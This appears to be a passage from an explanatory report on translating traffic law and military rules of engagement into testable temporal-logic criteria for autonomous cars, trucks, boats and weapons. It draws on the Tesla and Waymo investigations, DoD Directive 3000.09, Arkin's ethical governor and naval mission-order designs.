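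NHTSA opened a broader investigation in October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured. In most of the reports, the car drove through a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. A car that did this would satisfy the stop-sign formula, so a tester also has to check the rule against entering on red.

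Tesla classifies FSD as a system that a driver must supervise at all times, and the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic laws. NHTSA is therefore looking closely at whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. In December 2025 it followed up with *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter asking Tesla for information to assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

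### Speed limits

A speed limit can be written as □(*v* ≤ *L*), where *v* is the car's speed and *L* is the limit. But the limit changes along the road, and sometimes with the time of day, so the drafter has to write □(*v* ≤ *L*(*x*, *t*)), where *x* is the car's position and *t* is the time.

A lower limit applies from the sign onwards, so the car has to slow down before it gets there. A car going from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) to 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with gentle braking of 2 m/s² needs

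(27.8² − 13.9²) / (2 × 2) ≈ 145 m.

If the car's camera can read the sign only from 80 m away, the car has to brake at about 3.6 m/s², which passengers will notice. An engineer might prefer to give the car 5 seconds after the sign to slow down, but this conditional requirement with a deadline would be more lenient than the law. The better solution is to include the lower limit in the car's map, so that the car can start braking earlier.

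When the speed limit rises, the car must not speed up until it reaches the sign. For a 16 m lorry, the drafter must also specify whether the new limit applies when the front or the rear passes the sign. A cautious version applies a lower limit as soon as the front bumper passes the sign, and a higher one only once the rear bumper has passed. According to the summary on Justia, the software in Tesla's 2023 recall could respond insufficiently to changes in the posted speed limit.

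Maps don't fully solve the problem. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) interviewed legislators, road agencies, police and developers about making traffic law available as data. FHWA's *Chapter 3. Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development* reports that some limits apply to a whole class of road and have no sign, and that states and cities do not always keep their sign databases up to date. A tester who takes *L* from the same map as the car will miss every error in that map.

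Speed limits in school zones are harder to judge because a lower limit may apply only at certain hours. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for allegedly exceeding the posted limits in active school zones. The petition, recorded in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), included links to three videos and concerns an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA opened its review in October and had not yet decided whether to grant the petition. To judge such a video, an investigator has to know the car's speed and position, and whether the lower limit was in force at the time.

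A speed within the limit can be too fast for the conditions. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that a Waymo driverless taxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle, had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. That initial speed satisfies the formula wherever the limit is 20 or 25 mph, but it may be too fast beside parked cars when children are arriving at school. NHTSA is investigating the car's intended behaviour around schools as well as whether it kept to posted limits.

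The drafter also has to decide how much tolerance to allow. Police in Germany usually subtract 3 km/h from measured speeds up to 100 km/h, and 3% from higher speeds, to allow for measurement error. British police guidance suggests starting enforcement at 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. This threshold is for penalising drivers, and the legal limit is still 30 mph.

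The only tolerance in a behaviour criterion should be for measurement error. If the recorded speed *v* can be wrong by 1 km/h, the tester can use □(*v* ≤ *L* + 1), where *L* is the speed limit. A reading of 50.8 km/h in a 50 km/h zone is not a violation, because the true speed may have been 49.8 km/h. The car should aim for at most 49 km/h, since its own reading may be too low. A car that aims above the limit, for example at 33 mph because the police rarely act below 35 mph, breaks the rule.

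### A safe distance in metres

"Keep a safe distance" has no number in it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a way to calculate one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, imagines a bad case for one car following another. The leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes less hard than the leader. The distance is safe if the follower still stops in time:

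*d* = *vr* + ½*ar*² + (*v* + *ar*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the follower's speed and *w* is the leader's. *r* is the follower's reaction time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, and *b* is the braking it can be relied on to achieve. *B* is the hardest braking expected of the leader. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

In one example, two cars travel at 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s². The follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s².

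| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's travel at its original speed before it reacts | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Follower's braking distance, now from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.125 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25 m |
| Safe distance | | 40.375 m |

The answer of about 40 m happens to match the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which at 20 m/s is also 40 m. With the same assumptions, the formula gives 14 m at 10 m/s, where the two-second rule gives 20 m, and 79 m at 30 m/s, where the rule gives only 60 m. The formula's distance grows faster because braking distance increases with the square of the speed.

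Most of the 40 m comes from assuming that the follower brakes half as hard as the leader. If the follower can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to under 13 m. If its reaction time is 1 second instead of 0.5, the distance rises to 56.5 m. The formula defines "safe" using four assumptions, and whoever picks their values largely decides how close the car may drive. Those values can also be wrong, since the follower may not manage 4 m/s² on ice, and a leader that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than it would by braking at 8 m/s².

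Human drivers often keep less than this distance. A busy motorway lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour. At 20 m/s that means one car every 36 m, or a gap of about 31 m if each car is 5 m long. With gaps of 40.4 m, the same lane would carry about 1,590 cars an hour. If an automated car kept the full distance in such traffic, other drivers would probably move into the gap.

When another driver cuts in 15 m ahead, the gap immediately becomes too short, although the automated car has done nothing wrong. This violates the prohibition □(*gap* ≥ *d*). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead use a conditional requirement. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the follower may accelerate at no more than *a* during its reaction time and must then brake at *b* or harder until the danger has passed. A tester can check this from the trace without blaming the car for another driver's manoeuvre.

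### Encoding a traffic code

A car needs many such rules, and several groups have tried to translate larger parts of traffic law. *Mind the Gaps* covers rules 170 to 183 of the Highway Code, which deal with junctions. Its rules are in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The word "can" always means "has permission to", so a query about whether a car at the line "can" enter the junction returns whether it has permission, with the reasons.

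Only the rules with MUST or MUST NOT state legal duties. Most of the others describe how a good driver behaves, using wording such as "should" and "take extra care". *Mind the Gaps* acknowledges that a machine may need additional common-sense rules to apply them. For example, "take extra care" can only be checked once someone has specified a lower speed or a wider gap.

British law also treats the two groups differently. Under section 38 of the Road Traffic Act, failing to follow the Highway Code is not in itself an offence, but either side in a court case can rely on the failure as evidence. A tester should therefore record departures from "should" rules, but separately from offences such as running a stop sign.

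The encoded rules run in a simulation with three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. Simulated cameras record possible violations, and a separate program checks for a legal excuse, such as the vehicle that passed a red light being an ambulance. The camera's rule reports a possible violation if the light is red and the vehicle is not stopped. The rule has no condition about the stop line, so a car still braking 20 m before the light could be reported, depending on where the camera points. The simulation assumes that every sensor reading is correct. It provides good evidence that software can apply rules in readable English, but little evidence of how often those rules would give the right answer on a real road.

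Traffic laws in the United States also differ from state to state. Developers told FHWA that they want a consistent understanding of the law across the country, and gave four-way stops and entering a junction on yellow as examples of important differences. The Uniform Vehicle Code is only a model and has no legal force. The wording of the laws is another problem. Many place duties on a "person" or "driver", and some depend on a human being present, such as those requiring someone to put reflective triangles behind a broken-down lorry. FHWA proposes a data framework for these regulations, but its interviews suggest that collecting the laws would be only part of the work, because court decisions can change how a law applies without changing its text, and people sometimes break rules in widely accepted ways, for instance to get past a crash.

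Formal rules make some testing of traffic law possible, although one official who prepares traffic codes told FHWA that "there is no testing a law". Researchers can run a proposed wording on recorded traffic before anyone has to obey it. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has done this with German law. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) draws on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions to write rules for motorways, including rules on safe distance, speed, and unnecessary braking and stopping. After another car cuts in, the following vehicle has a fixed time to restore a safe distance. The researchers checked the rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. A 2022 paper from the group, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules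 in Temporal Logic*, extends the work to junctions.

A high violation rate in such recordings can mean that people drive badly or that the formula is too strict. The traffic-flow calculation above shows how a safe-distance formula could be too strict, since most drivers in a busy lane could violate it. Before using the formula to judge automated cars, a drafter should review some of the recorded violations and consider whether a court would also treat them as violations.

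Writing the formulas by hand takes people who know both law and logic. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) describe a system that uses a large language model to draft them. Guided by examples in its prompt, the model works through a traffic rule step by step and outputs a temporal-logic formula. They intend a person to remain involved, which is sensible because a wrong formula can look correct. For example, a model might leave the ten-second limit out of the stop-sign rule. A reviewer is more likely to notice this by running the formula on a few traces with known answers, such as the rolling stop in the table, a correct stop and a second trip past the same sign.

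### Waymo and the stopped school bus

In Texas, a driver who approaches a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off must stop before reaching it if its red signals are on. The driver must then wait until the signals go off, the bus moves, or the bus driver waves the car on. This is a conditional requirement. Let *signals* mean that such a bus is ahead, *waiting* that the car is standing still before reaching it, and *release* that one of those three things has happened:

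□(*signals* → ◇≤8 (*waiting* until *release*)).

The 8 seconds are an example value and give an approaching car time to brake. The rule also needs a conditional prohibition on passing the bus before *release*. Otherwise, a car could drive past in the first few seconds without violating the formula if the signals then went off.

Waymo's cars began to break this rule in September 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, explains that the cars also had instructions not to impede priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is another conditional requirement, roughly □(*impeding* → ◇≤t *move*). In some cases, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus determined that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the signals were still active.

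The instruction about priority vehicles predated the problem, which began when a software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. Using the new predictions, the car's software calculated that the car was impeding a vehicle, and it had no effective priority that kept the car waiting for the bus. The old instruction now applied in situations where it previously had not. Engineers therefore need to repeat the school-bus tests after changing the prediction software, even if the school-bus rule is unchanged.

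The first known case happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past. A rule that required cars only to *remain* stopped would not have covered this, because the car never stopped. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

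Waymo sent out a software fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. With the new software, the car no longer prioritises getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

The Austin school district had by then counted 19 violations. Its lawyer wrote that five came after Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to. Blad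 reports that by late January 2026 Austin's count had risen to 23, including some violations after the recall, and Atlanta had recorded nine.

A preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January that had a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

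The car was wrong about whether the bus's signals were active. The November fix could not have prevented this, because there was no conflict between rules to resolve. Waymo could require the car to wait if either its own sensors or the remote worker indicates active signals. Some cars would then wait needlessly behind parked buses, but that is a minor problem compared with driving past a child. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Comparing the car with human drivers may help a regulator judge the risk, but it doesn't change the verdict on the Waymo car.

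In July 2026, Waymo filed another recall, this time because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The school-bus violations had similar causes, with a badly chosen priority in the autumn and a condition the cars failed to recognise in January.

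On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

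That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. Waymo had said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters every week. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many of those buses had their signals on, and how many times the cars waited until the signals were turned off.

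## Military and naval rules written as behaviour criteria

The rule about stopping for a school bus is public, but many of the rules for an armed boat are in orders that outsiders never see. Several authorities write these rules, for different purposes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive usually known by its number, 3000.09, names most of the sources. It requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon-safety rules and the rules of engagement. The commander's orders for the mission add further rules.

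| Source | Who writes it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Governments, through treaties and long-standing practice | Decades |
| Rules of engagement | Governments and senior commanders | One operation |
| Mission orders | The commander of the mission | Hours or days |
| Weapon-safety rules | The armed service's engineers and safety officials | As long as the weapon is in service |

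The law of armed conflict, which American documents call the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take feasible precautions. Attackers must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit an attack that it forbids. Weapon-safety rules, which may include the rule against arming weapons near a naval vessel, mainly prevent accidents.

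These rules bind people, and a missile cannot have a legal duty, so engineers have to derive rules for the machine from the duties of those who use it. For example, they might derive "do not fire unless a camera has viewed the target area in the last 30 seconds" from a commander's duty to take precautions. A weapon can follow that rule even when its commander breaches that duty, for instance if the camera showed a school and nobody looked at the footage.

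Each of the four kinds of rule can come from any of these sources. In the examples below, the figures are illustrative.

| Kind | Rule for an uncrewed armed boat | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Show the operator at all times whether each weapon is armed | Weapon-safety rule |
| Prohibited | Never use a laser weapon designed to blind people permanently | Law of armed conflict |
| Conditionally required | Once an unidentified boat comes within 1,000 m, broadcast a warning within 10 seconds | Rules of engagement |
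| Conditionally prohibited | Do not fire while the target is outside the mission area | Mission order |

Some military rules change meaning when nobody is on board a vessel. American commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their unit, whatever else the rules of engagement restrict. An uncrewed boat has no crew to protect, so whoever drafts its rules has to decide whether it may fire to save itself. A Department of Defense directive does not require senior approval for weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects, not people.

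### US policy on autonomous weapons

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it.

The directive's best-known rule requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A tester cannot measure whether a level is appropriate, so the rule is not yet a behaviour criterion. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department of Defense for leaving the phrase undefined and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The 2023 text also replaced "shall be designed" with "will be designed". This may be only a change of style,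 since the directive also uses "will" for testing requirements that are clearly meant to be binding.

Another passage comes much closer to a checkable rule. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Let *overrun* mean that the weapon cannot finish within those limits, *ended* that it has stopped the engagement, and *approved* that the operator's approval to continue is in force:

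□(*overrun* → ◇≤2 (*ended* ∨ *approved*)).

The drafter has to supply the 2-second deadline, because the directive gives none. A missile travelling at 250 m/s covers 500 m in that time. The drafter also has to replace "input" with a narrower term, because otherwise an operator who answered "wait" would have given input, and the weapon could continue.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, certain non-lethal ones, and operator-supervised ones that defend bases or crewed platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference,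 so a team that retrains its target-recognition software has to judge whether the weapon needs another review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, as the defence secretary is now called, to update the 2023 text of the directive within 90 days of 5 June, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July the update was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version seems to have been announced by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

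Some doubt is reasonable, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new text. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the text as envisioning systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

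Formulas can distinguish a person who starts an action from a person who monitors it. If *approved* now means that the operator has approved this particular target, the first arrangement is □(*fire* → ◆≤60 *approved*), which prohibits the weapon from firing without a recent approval. The second might be □(*stop_order* → ◇≤2 ¬*fire*), which lets the weapon fire until someone orders it to stop. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could describe either rule, but they have different effects when the radio link fails. A weapon under the first rule soon has to hold fire, while a weapon under the second can continue because no stop order can reach it.

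Congress may put that phrase into law without settling the question. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not detail what the judgement would look like, but the draft would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

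There is also a dispute over which machines the directive should cover. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile that delivers the force, and that it should also cover the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. Including the software makes sense for drafting behaviour criteria. If a central program picks a target and a drone only flies to the coordinates, a rule against attacking hospitals has to apply to the program, because the drone may have no information about what is there.

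### What programmes write down about forbidden behaviour

Fasano and Silva examined how the US military handles such rules when it buys uncrewed submarines. They reviewed government reports, technical standards, earlier theses and journal articles, and compared published cases of uncrewed vehicles and of military systems with replaceable parts. They then built a framework for programme managers and engineers, based on problems that recurred in this material.

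They found that programmes write down what a vehicle must do, with figures for things such as detection and classification accuracy. Prohibitions are rarely written as formal requirements and usually appear only implicitly, in safety analyses and policy guidance. Engineers design to formal requirements and testers have to report on them, but both may miss a warning deep in a safety analysis.

The finding is plausible, but it is best read as the judgement of two experienced practitioners, Fasano and Silva, supported by published literature. They used only unclassified sources and did not survey the requirements of current programmes, so the finding does not come from a count. Some programmes may well keep good lists of forbidden behaviour in classified or proprietary documents.

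They describe a gap between the Department of Defense's policies, which call for AI that is reliable, traceable and governable, and the work of programme managers, who have no repeatable process for turning those words into requirements and tests. The department's directive, for example, tells officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for its AI principles but leaves them to decide what those requirements are. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover an uncrewed submarine that only surveys the seabed.

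The other part of the gap is in approval, because reviews before each stage of a programme rely on stable requirements, fixed software and predictable responses. Engineers can retrain an uncrewed submarine's software after officials have approved it, and the vehicle may then behave differently even though its requirements have not changed. At sea, an operator may be out of contact and unable to correct it.

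Fasano and Silva propose that programmes treat each prohibition as a requirement in its own right from the start. For a submarine that must stay 2 km from a seabed cable unless somebody authorises it to approach, the work might go as follows (the example is illustrative):

1. The team identifies the hazard, which is damage to the cable, and any policy that protects it.
2. They write the prohibition and record it beside the requirements for range and speed.
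3. They trace it to the parts of the software that plan routes and control the motors.
4. They test it in simulation and at sea, including cases where a current pushes the vehicle towards the cable.
5. They repeat those tests after every software update.

The limits would run in a "sidecar" container, a software package that runs beside the mission software and enforces the prohibitions. Engineers can replace a container without rebuilding everything around it, so a team can improve the search algorithm and leave the limits unchanged.

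Keeping the limits in separate software protects them from faulty updates, but not necessarily from faulty data. If both containers take the vehicle's position from the same navigation unit and that unit is wrong by 3 km, the sidecar will let the vehicle pass directly over the cable. Fixed limits also suit lasting rules, such as the ban on blinding lasers, better than rules of engagement, which may change before the next mission. Somebody therefore needs authority to load new rules of engagement.

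Fasano and Silva apply the framework to an invented but representative undersea programme and report that it helps identify risks earlier and make decisions clearer. An invented example can show that the steps fit together, but not that real teams would find more hazards. Fasano and Silva call for operational case studies to validate the framework.

### The ethical governor

A much earlier design stored rules separately according to how quickly they change. In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. It is named after the governor that keeps a steam engine's speed within bounds. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

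The governor stores each rule as a record of its type (prohibition or obligation), its source, whether it is active, and when it applies. The record also includes a plain description, so that an operator can find out why the governor stopped an attack. Rules from the law of war go into long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. Rules of engagement for the current mission go into short-term memory.

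One stored prohibition on cultural property forbids the drone from attacking a target it has identified if the target is close to a cultural landmark. In the notation for conditional prohibitions, this is □((*identified* ∧ *near_landmark*) → ¬*attack*).

Before the governor considers an attack, somebody must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. The attack then has to pass four checks:

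1. The drone must have identified the target with enough certainty. The commander sets the threshold before the mission.
2. No active prohibition may apply.
3. At least one active obligation must apply, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".
4. The governor must find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings within the limit for that target.

In the third check, the governor blocks an attack unless a rule requires it, even if no rule forbids it. The usual default would allow any attack that isn't forbidden. The "obligations" differ from conditional requirements because they never start an attack. The governor checks only what the drone's other software proposes, so a drone that ignores every convoy passes.

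For the fourth check, the governor starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release point that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is still above the permitted limit, it moves to a less effective weapon. The limit depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, only low damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The designers made up these limits and the weapon data below.

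| Weapon | Chance of destroying a small convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

In one simulated scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an area where it had permission to attack. The other software proposed an attack. The governor treated the cemetery as a cultural landmark, blocked the attack and reported which rule had stopped it.

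The formula is stricter than the law it came from, because its condition forbids attacking anything near cultural property, while the stored description forbids only attacks on the property itself. This is cautious, but an enemy who learned of it could gather in cemeteries to avoid attack.

In another scenario, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out an attack, and the obligation to engage convoys applied. The governor rejected release points where the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then chose one that spared both but could kill the people in the taxi.

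The choice of weapon depended on the order of the search. The governor tried the bomb first and found an acceptable release point, so it did not go on to evaluate a missile. If each of the drone's four Hellfires had an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four would have had about a 59% chance of success and a far smaller danger area. A military lawyer might ask whether using the missiles would have been better, since the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing a weapon.

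The building check also protects the building better than the people in it. With these figures, an apartment block 1,000 ft from the explosion is outside the radius for damage to buildings but well inside the radius for harm to civilians. The separate casualty estimate has to account for the residents, so a drafter who wants to protect them should write the rule about people.

### Recognising a lawful target

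Critics of such systems object that the difficult part of the decision comes before the rules apply. The governor receives "the target is an enemy soldier" as an input. To establish this, a soldier has to tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or a man who is surrendering from one who is reaching for a weapon. The simulated drone identified its targets correctly in both scenarios, so they show that the software can apply its rules to correct information but do not test whether it can make these distinctions.

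The law's categories often depend on similar judgements. The governor's rule that hospitals may "in no circumstances" be attacked uses the wording of Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention. Under Article 19, a hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, but only after a warning has gone unheeded. The governor's rule leaves out this exception, which was sensible because a machine would otherwise have to work out what people inside the building are doing.

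The governor's designers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption and expected it to become possible eventually. Until then, they relied on the certainty threshold. If the identification is not certain enough, the drone may not attack, although it can move to get a better view. They could add that the governor only examines attacks that other software has already proposed, so installing it does not create new ones.

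This reply works when the drone's confidence scores are reliable. With a threshold of 95%, at most 5% of the targets it accepts should be wrong, or 10 in 200. But recognition software can give wrong identifications high scores, especially in conditions unlike those in its training data, and then the threshold gives little protection. A better view will not always help either, because two officers watching the same clear video may disagree about whether a man is surrendering.

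The objection is much weaker for some targets, such as a missile flying towards a ship at twice the speed of sound, because nobody has to judge a missile's intentions. This helps to explain why the Department of Defense exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review only when they attack objects. A drafter could likewise allow the machine to act alone only against targets that it can recognise by measurable features, such as speed and heading.

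### Orders with constraints on each step

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School start from the orders that officers already write. They divide a mission into steps with constraints. Each step can end in success, failure or an exception, which occurs when the vehicle cannot continue the step within its constraints. The order specifies what the vehicle does next in each case.

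The following mission is an illustration. An uncrewed boat has to find a drifting mine and destroy it with an explosive charge.

| Step | Constraint | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go to the search area | Stay out of the ferry lane | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 2. Find the mine within 2 hours | Stay inside the search area | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3. Get the operator's permission to destroy it | Keep the charge disarmed | 4 | 5 | 5 |
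| 4. Destroy the mine | No other vessel within 1,000 m | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Report, warn other vessels and wait up to 6 hours for the operator to release the boat | Keep the charge disarmed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6. Go home | Stay out of the ferry lane | End | End | End |

Suppose the boat reaches the area, finds the mine after 50 minutes and gets permission to destroy it. While it prepares the charge, a fishing vessel comes within 800 m. The boat cannot destroy the mine without breaking the constraint, so step 4 ends in an exception. The boat disarms the charge, warns the fishing vessel and waits. Three hours later a navy crew takes over, the operator releases the boat and it goes home.

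If the charge had failed to explode, the boat would also have gone to step 5, but the record would show a failure. An engineer would then look at the charge, whereas after an exception the commander might choose a quieter time of day. In step 2, failure and exception lead to different actions. The boat goes home if it finds nothing, but holds its position and reports if it sees the mine drifting out of the search area.

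A commander can read this table without knowing temporal logic, and can sign it like any other order. It is also small enough to check completely. All 63 possible sequences of outcomes reach step 6, and none reaches step 4 without the operator's permission.

The table also mistakenly requires the charge to stay disarmed only in steps 3 and 5, so a boat that armed its charge on the way out of the harbour would break no rule. Constraints on individual steps work well for limits that apply to one part of a mission. Weapon-safety rules and the law of armed conflict apply throughout, so the drafter should put them in a separate list that covers every step.

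### From risk questions to requirements

To find possible rules, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre that works for the US Navy, compiled 565 questions about the risks of giving decisions to autonomous systems. They treated the questions as possible "shall" statements, the form in which engineers write requirements. The examples below use invented questions to show how a question can be turned into a requirement.

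| Question | Possible "shall" statement | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the vessel loses contact with its operator? | The vessel shall turn for its recovery point within 10 minutes of losing contact | Conditionally required |
| Could the vessel fire at something it has not identified? | The vessel shall not fire at a contact while its type is unknown | Conditionally prohibited |
| Do operators know when the vessel may act alone? | Operators shall pass a test on this before each deployment | None, since it applies to people |

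Long lists of questions help teams find subjects they have overlooked. A team that has spent months on navigation may never have discussed what the vessel should do after losing contact until they read a question about it. Teams still have to choose their own answers. One might choose 10 minutes and another 2 hours, depending on how often they expect the link to drop.

The word "possible" also matters, because no vessel needs all 565 statements. A team that adopted them all would have 159,330 pairs to check for conflicts. It would also need to separate the statements about the machine's conduct from those about training, maintenance and law, since a tester can check only the conduct statements against a trace.

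The prohibitions on such a list are particularly useful for certifying an uncrewed vessel. When an authority certifies a crewed ship, it can inspect the hull and engines and rely on licensed officers to refuse a dangerous order. An uncrewed vessel has no officers on board, so its certificate has to cover some of the conduct that would otherwise come from their training. A list of capabilities might include crossing a harbour at 15 knots, but the harbour master also needs to know that the vessel will not enter a closed channel or leave its berth with a broken radar.

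Prohibitions also give the certifier something stable to test. As Fasano and Silva argue, the limits on how the software in these vehicles behaves should stay in place even if the software changes after approval. The developer might replace the route planner three times in a year, and each version could choose different courses across the harbour. The certifier could not inspect every course, but could repeat the same closed-channel and broken-radar tests on each version and withdraw the certificate if a version failed any of them.

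## Checking the rules before an agent is put to use

The stop-sign formula gives the same result whether a truck failed to detect the sign, misjudged its distance, or located it correctly but did not stop. Testers therefore check detection, distance estimation and the response to the sign separately, as well as testing the whole truck.

### One duty, many tests

Tate and colleagues split the rule "must stop at stop signs" into smaller tasks for their driverless tractor-trailer, and state what each task needs and what it has to deliver. Their figures are only illustrative.

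| Task | What it needs | What it must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the sign | No figure | 99.999% detection at 50 m |
| Locate the sign | 99.999% detection at 40 m, and the truck's own position to within 1 m² | The sign's position to within 1 m³, at 50 m |
| Decide to stop | The sign's position to within 2 m³, at 50 m, and 99.999% detection of cars at 40 m | No figure |

A detection rate of 99.999% means the truck misses one sign in 100,000. To stop, it has to detect the sign, locate it and decide to stop. The chance that it succeeds at all three is the product of the success rates, if testers measure each task on cases where the earlier tasks succeeded. If each rate is 99.999%, the truck would run about three signs in 100,000.

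However, the decision to stop has no accuracy figure of its own, so a truck that never decided to stop could still meet every figure in the table. If the software decided correctly 99.9% of the time, the truck would run about one sign in 1,000, and a better camera would hardly help.

The distances need checking too. The locating software has to deliver a position at 50 m, but its input requirements allow a detector that works only from 40 m. If the developer switched to such a detector, every input would meet its specification and the output would come too late. With a one-second reaction time and braking of 4 m/s², a truck can stop within 50 m only if it is travelling at about 59 km/h or less. At higher speeds, it would have to detect the sign sooner or have it on a map.

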